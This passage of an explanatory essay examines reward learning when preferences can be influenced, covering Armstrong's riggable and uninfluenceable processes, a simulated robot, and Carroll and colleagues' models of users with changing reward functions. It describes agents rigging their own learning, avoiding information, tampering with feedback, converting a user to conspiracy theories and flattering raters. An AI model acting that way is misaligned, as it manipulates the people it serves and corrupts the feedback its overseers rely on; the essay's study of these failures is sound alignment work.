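When the parents agree, the right career is the one they would both name, which is banker in one environment and doctor in the other. The child can find out which environment she is in by asking either parent.

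No such rule exists when the parents' answers are independent. There are then four equally likely environments, including one where the child's mother would say banker and her father would say doctor. If the child asks her mother in that environment, she hears "banker" and becomes certain that banker is right, so banker has to be right there. But if she asks her father instead, she hears "doctor" and becomes certain that doctor is right, so doctor has to be right there too, which is a contradiction.

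Being unriggable is a weaker condition. After any history, we can average the reward functions, weighting each by its probability:

average(*h*) = Σ P(*R* | *h*) × *R*

Let *g* be what has happened so far. A process is unriggable if, for every *g*, the expected value of this average,

Σ P(*h* | *g*, π) × average(*h*),

is the same for every policy π. In words, the learner cannot expect its own actions to push its conclusion in any particular direction. For the child, it means that her chance of ending up with the banker reward function must not depend on whom she asks. If it does depend on that, the process is riggable.

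Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because nobody can expect evidence about a settled fact to shift their beliefs in a particular direction. An unriggable learner can still decide how much to learn. In a post introducing the paper, *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong gives the example of a coin that has landed out of sight. The learner can look at the coin and become certain, or not look and keep the probability of heads at 50%. Neither choice makes heads more likely on average, whereas turning the coin to heads would.

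In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey, who also studies the incentives of AI systems, suggested that an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on any individual, while the weaker condition requires only that the average effect is zero. When a child's parents give independent answers, asking her mother instead of her father makes her a banker in one environment and a doctor in another. The two effects cancel out, but each would matter a great deal to the child.

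### Manipulation that leaves the odds unchanged

An agent can gain by steering what it learns even when the effects cancel out on average. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent will play white and score 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent will play black and score 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the reward functions and plays to lose.

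Armstrong had described a related problem in 2015. The agent can make three of whichever is easier, cake or death, or one of the harder. It does not yet know which is easier but will find out before it acts. As long as it considers cake and death equally likely to be right, it expects 1.5 points from making three of the easier one. If someone reliable told it that the harder one was right, it would make one of those, for 1 point. It would therefore avoid hearing this, even though the news would not make either cake or death more likely to be right.

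An unriggable process can also stop being unriggable when the learner gets new information. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a later post, Armstrong supposes that the child finds one parent's diary. If her mother's diary shows that she would say banker, asking her mother is certain to produce that answer, while asking her father still has a 50% chance of producing it. The child can now influence the outcome by choosing whom to ask. If her parents had settled on an answer together, she would have learned from the diary what both would say and gained no such power.

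Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process is equivalent, in expectation, to an uninfluenceable one if the set of environments is large enough. The later post illustrates this with a ghost who has a firm opinion about a child's career. The ghost possesses whichever parent the child asks and dictates the answer. The child hears each answer exactly as often as she would from two independent parents, but both answers now come from the ghost.

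The proof doesn't give us any reason to believe in the ghost, though, and it can also produce strange reward functions. In one solution for the four original environments, if both parents would say "banker", the right reward function is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function, which is worth 14.5 points. If the parents would disagree, it is half of each, which is worth 5.5 points. A child who hears "banker" from her mother is equally likely to be in either of these environments, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is the 10 points she expects. But nobody would think that the first combination is the right goal for a child whose parents both recommended banking.

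### Worse whichever career is right

The child can harm herself more obviously when the process is riggable. Suppose her mother will certainly say banker and her father will certainly say doctor, and asking her mother now loses her 1 point whichever career is right.

| | If banker is right | If doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask her mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask her father | 10 | 1 |

Asking her father is better in both columns. Yet a child who maximises her expected reward will ask her mother, because that makes her a banker with 9 points, while asking her father would make her a doctor with 1. She is comparing the top left of the table with the bottom right, because her choice of whom to ask also sets the standard for judging the result.

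Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if the best policy would sacrifice reward with certainty under some relabelling of the reward functions. A relabelling replaces the reward functions with others in a way that preserves weighted averages, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

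The second result is weaker than it may sound, because they construct the relabelling specially for the purpose. For the child, it could change the scores like this:

| | New banker function | New doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask her mother | 1 | −1 |
| Ask her father | 2 | 0 |

She again asks her mother, because that gives her 1 point as a banker instead of 0 as a doctor, even though asking her father would score a point higher in both columns. With the original scores and no penalty, she lost nothing by asking her mother. So a riggable process doesn't always cause a guaranteed loss with its actual reward functions, but the theorem shows that nothing in the structure of the process prevents one.

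### A robot that avoids its parents

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example with a simulated robot on a small grid. Money lies directly north of the robot's starting square and a stethoscope directly south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 points if banker is right, the stethoscope is worth 1 if doctor is right, and each move subtracts 0.1. The first parent the robot reaches determines which career is right. Until then, the robot treats the two careers as equally likely to be right.

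They trained a standard robot and a counterfactual robot by trial and error, repeating the training 1,000 times for each situation. The counterfactual robot treats the answer the mother would give as correct, whether or not it asks her. The table gives each robot's expected score once it has learned its best policy.

| Parents' answers | What the standard robot does | Its score by its own measure | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual robot's score |
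|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, either equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Agree, either equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents disagree, the standard robot can predict that the mother will say banker, but it still walks over to her because its learning process makes it certain only after it hears her answer. The detour adds four moves.

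When both parents would say doctor, the standard robot stays away from them for the same reason. As long as it hasn't asked, it gives the banker function a weight of one half, so taking the money is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9

If the robot asked the father and fetched the stethoscope, it would get only 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. By the mother's answer, the money is worth nothing and the robot has wasted a move, so it gets −0.1. This process is riggable even though the parents agree, because the robot can choose not to ask.

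### What the mother would have said

The counterfactual robot avoids these failures because Armstrong and colleagues changed what it has to learn. In their example, we tell an agent to maximise a reward function written and placed in an envelope. If the function was put there an hour ago, the agent can't influence what it is. If we tell the agent to maximise whichever function will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. We could instead tell it to maximise the function that would have been there in an hour if we had never turned it on. The agent could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

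To apply this to any learning process, designers choose a default policy, which is a way the learner could have acted. The right reward function is then whatever the process would have concluded if the learner had followed the default:

P(*R* | *E*) = Σ P(*h* | default, *E*) × P(*R* | *h*)

The sum covers every complete history. What the learner actually does appears nowhere on the right-hand side, so the process is uninfluenceable.

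The default policy on the grid was to go east three times, which takes the robot to the mother, and her answer is correct only for that reason. If Armstrong and colleagues had made west the default, the father's answer would have been correct instead. In the top row of the table, the standard robot would then have scored −0.5 for taking the money, not 9.5. With independent parents, its 5.2 would have been entirely genuine. The robot would have behaved the same way under either default, so we can't call its choice of parent a mistake without first deciding which parent counts.

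The score of −0.1 is more robust, because either parent would have said doctor. But even this score depends on a default of asking someone. If the default had been to ask nobody, the two careers would have kept equal weight and the robot would have scored 4.9.

The method therefore depends on a good default policy. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) recommends it where a suitable one exists, but not where people are supposed to have real control over the agent. A mother who changed her mind after talking to the robot could not change its goal, because the goal depends on what she would have said under the default policy.

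The same choice comes up when designers want to limit how much an AI system changes people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran propose measuring the change against a baseline policy. The baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings, but for an educational system it might be what a human tutor would do. They consider the choice partly moral, and warn that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

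If the default is that an adviser begins with income, job A is correct for the client, and if he begins with family, job B is. If the default is that nobody advises her, her preference may still not be fully defined.

### Removing the motive to steer

Later researchers have tried to remove a learner's reason to steer people without claiming to know what those people should want. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises several earlier methods, including the counterfactual one. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent is trained on the effects its actions would have if the delicate part stayed as it would have been under a default action. A recommendation system trained this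 way is not rewarded for making its users' tastes more predictable, so it has no incentive to try.

A system that isn't trying to change people's tastes may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also need the delicate part, here people's tastes, to be stable, meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed unless something pushes it on purpose. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but would survive being used as a mallet. They note that several earlier methods relied on this assumption without acknowledging it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but preferences that people construct while answering a question may not be. For example, a starting price taken from people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay, even though nobody chose the number to persuade them.

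In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that can influence all the feedback it receives. In their method, the agent asks for approval of one action and independently chooses which action to take, so it can't win approval for an action by using that action to corrupt the feedback. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) go further and allow the person's reward function to change during the interaction.

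A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* made a more basic criticism. An agent could be certain from the start, whatever happens, that its reward is the amount its human teacher smiles. Nothing can influence its view of the reward function, so it fully meets the condition, but it has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Making the learning process uninfluenceable protects the agent's conclusion about what someone wants but may do little to protect that person.

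The condition is also hard to meet in practice. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to get a great deal right in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. That is difficult for designers who are using a learning process because they couldn't write down what people want.

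### A fact for the learner to find

A process can also be uninfluenceable and still learn the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI system that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and meets two guards, one of whom always lies. If it immediately asks a random guard and believes the answer, that is proper learning by Armstrong's standard, even though the guard may well be the liar. A more careful system might first work out which guard is honest and commit to that guard's answer only once it is sure, but this process is riggable. If the system suspects that the honest guard will say "cake" and death is easier to provide, it can avoid ever becoming completely sure.

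Armstrong's explanation is that what people say and do doesn't establish what they prefer without a rule connecting the two. He compares this to David Hume's point that we cannot derive an ought from an is. He suspects that the "true" preference for cake or death is ill-defined, and arguably doesn't exist. Someone who believes in true preferences could reply that the right rule is often obvious. If a thirsty traveller asks for water, we hardly need a theory to conclude that he wants it. The rule is harder to find when the same person would sincerely give different answers.

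Suppose an assistant knows that the client will come to want job A if it starts with income and job B if it starts with family. If it accepts whatever she says at the end, its learning process is riggable, just as the child's is when her parents are certain to disagree. This doesn't show that the client's preference was underdefined, because she might have preferred job A all along and the assistant might have talked her out of it by starting with family. Its process would be equally riggable in that case, but there would be a fact about her preference for a better process to find, which there wouldn't be if her preference was underdefined.

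The assistant could still learn in an uninfluenceable way. The client would answer differently after different openings, and the assistant did not create that fact about her. Its designers could have it predict both answers and always act on the one she would give if asked about income first. The assistant would then have no reason to manipulate the conversation, because nothing she said could change which answer it acted on. But by choosing that rule, the designers would have chosen job A for her.

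## Which version of a person an AI assistant should serve

Designers who make an assistant act only on the answer the client would give after talking about income have chosen to serve one version of her and ignore another. Assistants can face the same choice when people change their minds. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Refusing would serve the Alice who gave the first instruction, while placing the order would serve the Alice who is asking now.

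The choice gets harder if the assistant helped change Alice's mind. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up eating badly, feeling content and approving of the assistant's influence, though the outcome would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

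### A person with several reward functions

The child who asked her parents about careers was trying to find out which reward function was right. Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a separate reward function for each cognitive state, and they don't assume that one of these functions is right. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges the assistant's behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Because each state has its own reward function, each is in effect a different self. The assistant's actions can change the world, the person's cognitive state, or both.

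Any self can score any turn, including turns when the person is in another state. A sober man, for example, can say how he would like a bartender to treat him when he is drunk. A policy is best by a given reward function if that function gives it the highest expected total score over all turns. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

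More information would not remove the ambiguity. In the model, the assistant already knows every reward function and how each action would change the person, but its designers still need a rule for deciding whose scores to use.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an assistant can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone on each turn. At first, Bob gives 10 points to every turn when it leaves him alone and −100 to every turn when it shows him conspiracy theories, even if he would enjoy them by then. One turn of conspiracy theories converts him. The converted Bob gives 100 points to every turn with conspiracy theories and −100 to every turn without them. If the assistant stops showing them, he goes back to his old views.

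| Over three turns | Scored by the original Bob | Scored by the converted Bob | Scored by Bob as he is at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The two Bobs disagree about which policy is best, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. The last column shows a tempting way to settle it, which is to let Bob judge each moment as he lives it. The original Bob suffers through the first turn, and the converted Bob enjoys the rest. Over *H* turns,

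total from converting him = −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200

total from leaving him alone = 10*H*

Over two turns, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three turns, the scores are 100 and 30, and the gap keeps growing with more turns. An assistant that maximises moment-by-moment satisfaction and plans at least three turns ahead will therefore convert Bob against his wishes.

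Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, optimize roughly this objective. The systems' reward usually comes from clicks and other engagement, which users provide in whatever state they are in at the time.

If the original Bob minded his conversion enough, he could score it far below −100, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep changing their scores in response without end. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which is as hard to establish for them as it was for the future parent whose scores Pettigrew averaged.

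Moment-by-moment scoring can favor influencing a person even when all of their selves would rather be left alone. Suppose a woman's ordinary self gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, while her influenced self gives 25 and 20. Both selves prefer that the assistant leave her alone. Over three turns, leaving her alone scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because her influenced self gives both options more points.

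A defender could say that she enjoys her life more this way. Carroll and colleagues would respect her autonomy instead, because her selves agree and she should be the one to compare them. Their view seems right if the scores come from her own judgements of what the assistant should do. If the scores measured her happiness, the defender would have a stronger case.

### Serving the self who was there first

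An assistant that serves the preferences Bob has when they first meet won't turn him into a conspiracy theorist if he isn't one yet. But if he already is one, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he returned to his old views, it would convert him again over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because while he is locked in he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

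Such an assistant can still have a reason to change someone, even though it gains nothing from pleasing a later self. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Derek Parfit. In it, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, though his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it.

An assistant that serves the ambitious Derek will push him into poetry and keep him there, although the poet he becomes would rate every turn −10. He comes to hate poetry because he is living the life he asked for, not because the assistant tries to make him hate it. Different numbers in the example could make his later misery arbitrarily large.

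It is less clear that the assistant wrongs Derek than that it wrongs Bob. Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, and many people accept years of misery for something they think worth doing. But he may not have expected to stop thinking it worth doing, and if he does, an assistant that ignores the change is serving a past version of him.

### Eight objectives

An assistant that judges each moment by what the person wants at that moment leaves Derek alone but converts Bob. If it serves the person's initial self instead, it leaves the original Bob alone but pushes Derek into poetry. Carroll and colleagues compare these two objectives with six others.

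| Objective | What it evaluates | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each turn, by the self the person is at the time | It can pay to create a self who is easier to satisfy, like the converted Bob |
| Final reward | Every turn, by the self at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in a single turn |
| Initial reward | Every turn, by the self at the start | It can lock in existing views, or push Derek into a life he hates |
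| Natural shifts reward | Each turn, by the self the person would have been by then without the assistant | The assistant can't help people grow beyond that self, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each turn, by the current self, using only policies that leave the person's selves developing as they would have without the assistant | It rules out helpful influence and often leaves little except inaction |
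| Myopic reward | Only the next turn, by the current self | It misses later costs, and keeps a converted Bob converted |
| Privileged reward | Every turn, by one reward function that someone considers correct | Someone has to choose the function, and satisfying it can still change the person, as with Derek |
| ParetoUD | Each policy as a whole, by every self the person could become | It often permits only inaction |

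Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more, is one example of privileged reward. Pettigrew's weighted average would be another way to combine the selves, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

Final reward has some appeal because people often understand an experience better afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think it roughly describes how developers train chatbots on human ratings. A rater reads a whole response before judging it, so a response can score well by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues admit that it is a stretch to say someone's preferences change while reading a few paragraphs. The comparison is more convincing for a long conversation that the user rates only at the end.

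An assistant could judge its actions by the selves a person would have become without it. This avoids some lock-in, because people's views change even without an assistant. It doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone without requiring someone to decide first which of their selves is right.

### Planning less far ahead

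Converting Bob isn't worthwhile over one or two turns, so designers might try to prevent manipulation by making assistants plan less far ahead. This can work because an assistant that plans five turns ahead won't discover a way of changing someone that takes ten, and it has less time to make up for what it loses by changing them.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this last point for people with two possible selves and a change they can't undo. Suppose that, in the long run, the influenced self would give a higher average score per turn than the original self would under any policy that left the person unchanged. An assistant that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will then influence the person.

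But a system with a short planning horizon also ignores the harm it does later. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less next week. A system optimized only for the next click will use the headline, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon might also allow a system to learn how to make people addicted.

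Making an assistant plan either further or less far ahead may lead it to influence people. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 point a turn. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two turns, then earns 9 points in the third and one point fewer each turn after that. Influence earns more in total if the assistant plans 6 to 15 turns ahead, but not if it plans fewer or more.

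Designers may also be wrong about how far ahead their system looks, because a system that makes one choice at a time can still behave as if it plans ahead. Imagine a simplified video site whose system always recommends the video it expects to lead to the longest viewing session, without planning what to recommend after that. The length of a session depends on later recommendations, so each time engineers retrain the system, its predictions reflect what the previous version went on to recommend. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same behaviour as planning the whole session.

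### When every self must agree

ParetoUD is a proposal by Carroll and colleagues for allowing influence only when it is clearly good. Its main condition is that every self the person could become must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction:

expected total under the policy ≥ expected total under inaction, for every self

The assistant also has to rule out any policy if another would be better for one self and no worse for the others. This doesn't require comparing one self's points with another's, so the selves don't need a common scale.

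The condition sometimes lets an assistant influence a major choice. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to pursue either career. Taylor would end up preferring whichever career they took up, but the undecided Taylor and both future Taylors agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

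The client torn between job A and job B could be in Taylor's position. Suppose that without the assistant she would drift into job C, which she would rank below the other two whatever weight she adopted. The assistant may then steer her towards either job A or job B, but the condition doesn't determine which.

Suppose that she would take job B without the assistant. The self who gives income a weight of 0.4 prefers job B and would veto any attempt to steer her towards job A. The assistant would therefore have to leave her with job B, even though her other possible self would have preferred job A. This gives special protection to whatever would happen without the assistant, simply because it is the default.

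Inaction is the only permissible choice for Bob, because both his original and converted selves have a veto. The original Bob objects to any conspiracy theories. The converted Bob might stop the assistant from giving the original Bob a good book on how to spot a hoax, even though the converted Bob might never exist unless an assistant created him. Many real decisions have at least one possible self who would object, especially when an assistant could change someone a great deal.

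Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because inaction always meets the condition, and they expect it to recommend inaction in most realistic cases. Taylor's example shows that the first objection isn't enough by itself, because an assistant must do better than inaction when every self agrees that it can. Kanwal and Tran are probably right about realistic cases, though, since people's possible selves rarely agree as neatly as Taylor's do. Carroll and colleagues accept that the condition is very conservative, and suggest that designers should consider whether to build an assistant at all if it can't do anything clearly good.

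### The same numbers in another story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. If it does, she feels energised and is glad of the nudge. She then wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, although she knows she won't want it at the time.

Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob. When tired, she gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to being nudged, and when energised, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being nudged. Each action also changes her just as it changes him. Yet many people who would object to the assistant converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana.

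The two cases have identical selves, actions and scores, so if these judgments about them are both right, no objective that uses only those three things can get both cases right. A designer could write one rule for fitness trainers and another for news feeds, but a general-purpose assistant is used in far too many situations for anyone to write a rule for each.

The mathematics leaves out facts that could justify treating Bob and Diana differently, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false and whether Diana signed up for a trainer because she wanted someone to push her. Philosophers who judge a preference by how it formed rely on this kind of information. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might settle such cases, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant and turn it into scores. The verdict on Diana is also open to dispute, because she might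 have a good reason for spending the evening on the couch.

### Limits on how a person may change

In this model, a person can object to influence only by giving low scores to the actions that cause it. They can't directly score a change from one self to another, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Kanwal and Tran try to judge the changes themselves. In Constructive Alignment, an assistant tries to improve a person's well-being, but may use only policies that respect certain limits on how the person changes. They propose five:

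- Inner coherence: the assistant must not cause too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences must not move too far from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the assistant must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape preferences.
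- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the assistant is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

These limits allow more than ParetoUD does. For example, a tutor could help a student come to love mathematics even if some possible version of the student would rather have been left alone.

Checking whether the final self approves helps detect regret. Derek the poet would wish the assistant had never encouraged him, so his case would fail the test of reflective endorsement, but Bob's would pass because the converted Bob is delighted. A manipulator, like the hypnotist, can change what people approve of as well as what they want. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could check for approval over a period instead of at a single moment. That would catch influence that soon wears off, but a lasting conversion would still pass if the checks began after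 it.

Other limits might still protect Bob. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to him would breach epistemic integrity. But some influences contain no falsehoods, like the imaginary novel that turns altruists into egoists. Bounded influence might rule out a change that large, but it could also rule out an equally large improvement.

Inner coherence is easy to achieve in the wrong way. Kanwal and Tran describe someone who earns money to support a family but works such long hours that family life suffers. They suggest the person might revise the goal of earning money so that it supports the family again. An assistant could also remove the conflict by persuading the person to care less about the family.

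For the client with two honest advisers, the limits don't favour either one. Suppose we measure influence by how far her weight for income moves from 0.50, where it would have stayed without advice. Kanwal and Tran add up this distance over time. When the adviser who starts with income presents his ten considerations, the total is

(0.02 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.10) + (0.09 + 0.08 + 0.07 + 0.06 + 0.05) = 0.65

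The adviser who starts with family moves her weight by the same amounts in the other direction, so his total is also 0.65. Any limit on influence will allow both advisers or neither. Both tell her only true things, and she approves of the result either way.

Adding up the distance also has the odd effect of counting a lasting change again at every step. The client's weight ends 0.05 away from the baseline, so each further step adds 0.05 to the total. Over a long enough period, even a small change that she is glad of will push the total past any fixed limit.

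### Well-being as a fixed target

If the limits allow both advisers, the assistant has to choose the one that would do more for the client's well-being. Kanwal and Tran define this as her "true experienced well-being" over the whole period, including both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of her preferences. The assistant can't observe this directly, so it has to estimate it from what she says and does.

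This brings back a fixed target, even though it lets her preferences change. It assumes there is a fact about how well each possible course of her life would go, which the assistant can estimate well or badly. That is a reasonable view of well-being, but it doesn't establish what she really wants. If job A is better for her by the standard of objective flourishing, it is better whether or not she wants it.

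If satisfying her preferences makes the difference, designers have to decide which of her selves' preferences count, and they need something like one of the eight objectives to do that. The word "experienced" suggests letting each self judge its own moments, but that rule led to Bob's conversion.

Kanwal and Tran don't claim to have solved this. They write that once preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined "without further normative commitments" about which changes are improvements, and they present their five limits as one possible set. The limits seem more useful as safeguards than as part of a definition, because an assistant that has misjudged the client's well-being will probably do less damage if it can't mislead her or close off her options.

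### Keeping up with a changing user

Most developers are not yet close to applying such limits. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that most metrics and modelling techniques for language models don't account for changing preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether assistants can track these changes. It uses months of generated conversation with simulated users whose preferences change after life events, and includes the old preferences as distractors, so an assistant that relies on an outdated preference makes a mistake.

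That test is sensible for someone who has had a baby and no longer wants late-night restaurant suggestions. It would be a poor guide for Alice, who gave her first instruction because she expected to change her mind. An assistant that sided with her current self would ignore that instruction.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine the opposite danger, that an assistant holds people to values they would otherwise outgrow. Building on Kanwal and Tran's work, they model a population in which each person has an assistant that learns their values and pulls them back towards what it has learned. Leaving out the influence of other people and random changes, the model has two rules:

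new values = *V* + *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

new model = (1 − *λ*)*M* + *λV*

Here *V* is what the person values, *M* is the assistant's model of *V*, and *E* is what would suit the person's circumstances best. *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *w* is how fast the person learns from experience, and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its model.

Suppose that *V* and *M* start at 0, *w* is 0.1, *α* is 0.3, and circumstances change so that *E* becomes 1. After ten steps, the person's values reach 0.65 without an assistant, 0.49 with an assistant that updates quickly (*λ* = 0.5), and 0.33 with one that updates slowly (*λ* = 0.1).

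Tomašev and colleagues also describe trust traps, in which a person and an assistant go on agreeing with each other while both lose touch with the person's circumstances. This can happen because, in their model, people rely on an assistant more when its picture of their values is accurate. As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues favour assistants that adapt more as people and circumstances change.

These results come from equations and simulations, not from observing real users. They also depend on the assumption that people do better when their values fit their surroundings. If everyone around Bob became a conspiracy theorist, a conspiracy theorist's values might suit his circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not making ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

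Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that human values give AI systems a single, static target, partly because the systems can change the values by which people later judge them. Großmann calls this performative target shift. Großmann would judge a system by a target fixed in advance, so that people can't call any bad result misalignment in hindsight. That makes alignment easier to test, but a target that simply records what a person wants today would lock in those wants, just as judging the system by the person's initial reward function would.

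*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes "legitimate" changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI system should take into account, from others it might ignore. For instance, the system should probably follow someone's later decisions if they are better thought out. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) asks whether assistants should preserve existing preferences or encourage legitimate changes, and what would make a change legitimate. It also suggests that users should be able to recognise an assistant's actions as ones they would or could have taken themselves, though the client could recognise herself in accepting either job.

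To tell which changes are legitimate, an assistant would need to know what caused them. If Alice orders fast food every Friday for a year, she may have settled on a less strict diet, or her assistant's reassurances may have worn down her resolve. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated requests are not necessarily evidence of an independent preference. *HorizonBench* generates the event that causes each simulated user to change, so the cause is known, but Alice's assistant has only its conversations with her, including its own replies.

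## Ways to decide without a single true preference

Alice's assistant has to place or refuse her fast-food order, even if no fact about her settles what she really wants. Doctors and careers advisers are often in the same position. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several ways to decide what to do when a person's preferences depend on how they were asked. Some give no answer in the hardest cases, and others rely on someone else to supply part of the answer.

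### Keeping what every frame agrees on

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, set aside the question of what people really want. They aim to respect people's choices, and ask what to do when the choices conflict. They describe each choice by a pair, (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of available options. *d* is an ancillary condition, or frame: a feature of the situation that may affect what someone chooses but that a planner treats as irrelevant, such as the order of the options. Then

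*x* P\* *y* if the person never chooses *y* in any (*X*, *d*) where both *x* and *y* are available.

Suppose the client is choosing between jobs A, B and C, and job C scores lower than the other two on both income and family life. Her ranking depends on how her adviser opens the conversation.

| What the adviser opens with | Her ranking afterwards |
|---|---|
| Income | A, B, C |
| Family | B, A, C |
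| A story about a man whose long hours put him in hospital | B, C, A |

With only the income and family openings, she never takes job C when job A or job B is available, so A P\* C and B P\* C. Her choices between A and B conflict, so P\* doesn't rank them and rules out only job C.

If we add the hospital story, she would take C over A in that frame, so A P\* C no longer holds and only B P\* C is left. If job B then fell through, P\* would not rank A above C. Adding frames can only remove rankings, because every frame must agree on a ranking for it to hold.

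Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* never forms a cycle, so nobody can use it to turn a person into a money pump. It also never implies that someone could have improved on a choice they made in one of the frames that count, and every other rule with that property draws fewer distinctions. If each frame produces its own consistent ranking of the same options, P\* requires all of a person's possible selves to agree, though without giving inaction a special status.

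The main objection is that P\* is least helpful when people most need guidance. Infante and colleagues call it "rather unhelpful" in its basic form. When an arbitrary number influences how much wine someone buys, P\* allows any amount from what they would buy after seeing the lowest number to what they would buy after seeing the highest.

Excluding some frames would make P\* more decisive, but Bernheim and Rangel want a reason for each exclusion. The main reason they accept is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. Nobody would conclude that these visitors prefer being hit by a car. We could exclude the hospital story for the same reason if it left the client wrongly believing that job A involves weekend work. This reason would not apply if she understood the job perfectly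 and the story just stuck in her mind, and it doesn't apply to the honest advisers who start with income or family.

When people's choices change with the circumstances, often nobody has misunderstood the options. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. They all knew what an apple and a Mars bar were like. Their hunger when choosing was a poor reason to want a different snack a week later, but we can't tell from that whether choosing the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

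We might ask the client which adviser she would rather rely on. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is just another choice, made under its own conditions. We would have to explain why it should overrule the others. If we did that by asking her to choose again, we would have to justify relying on that choice too.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves", which sounds like a way to help people without imposing anyone else's values. The phrase doesn't specify when the choosers should make that judgment.

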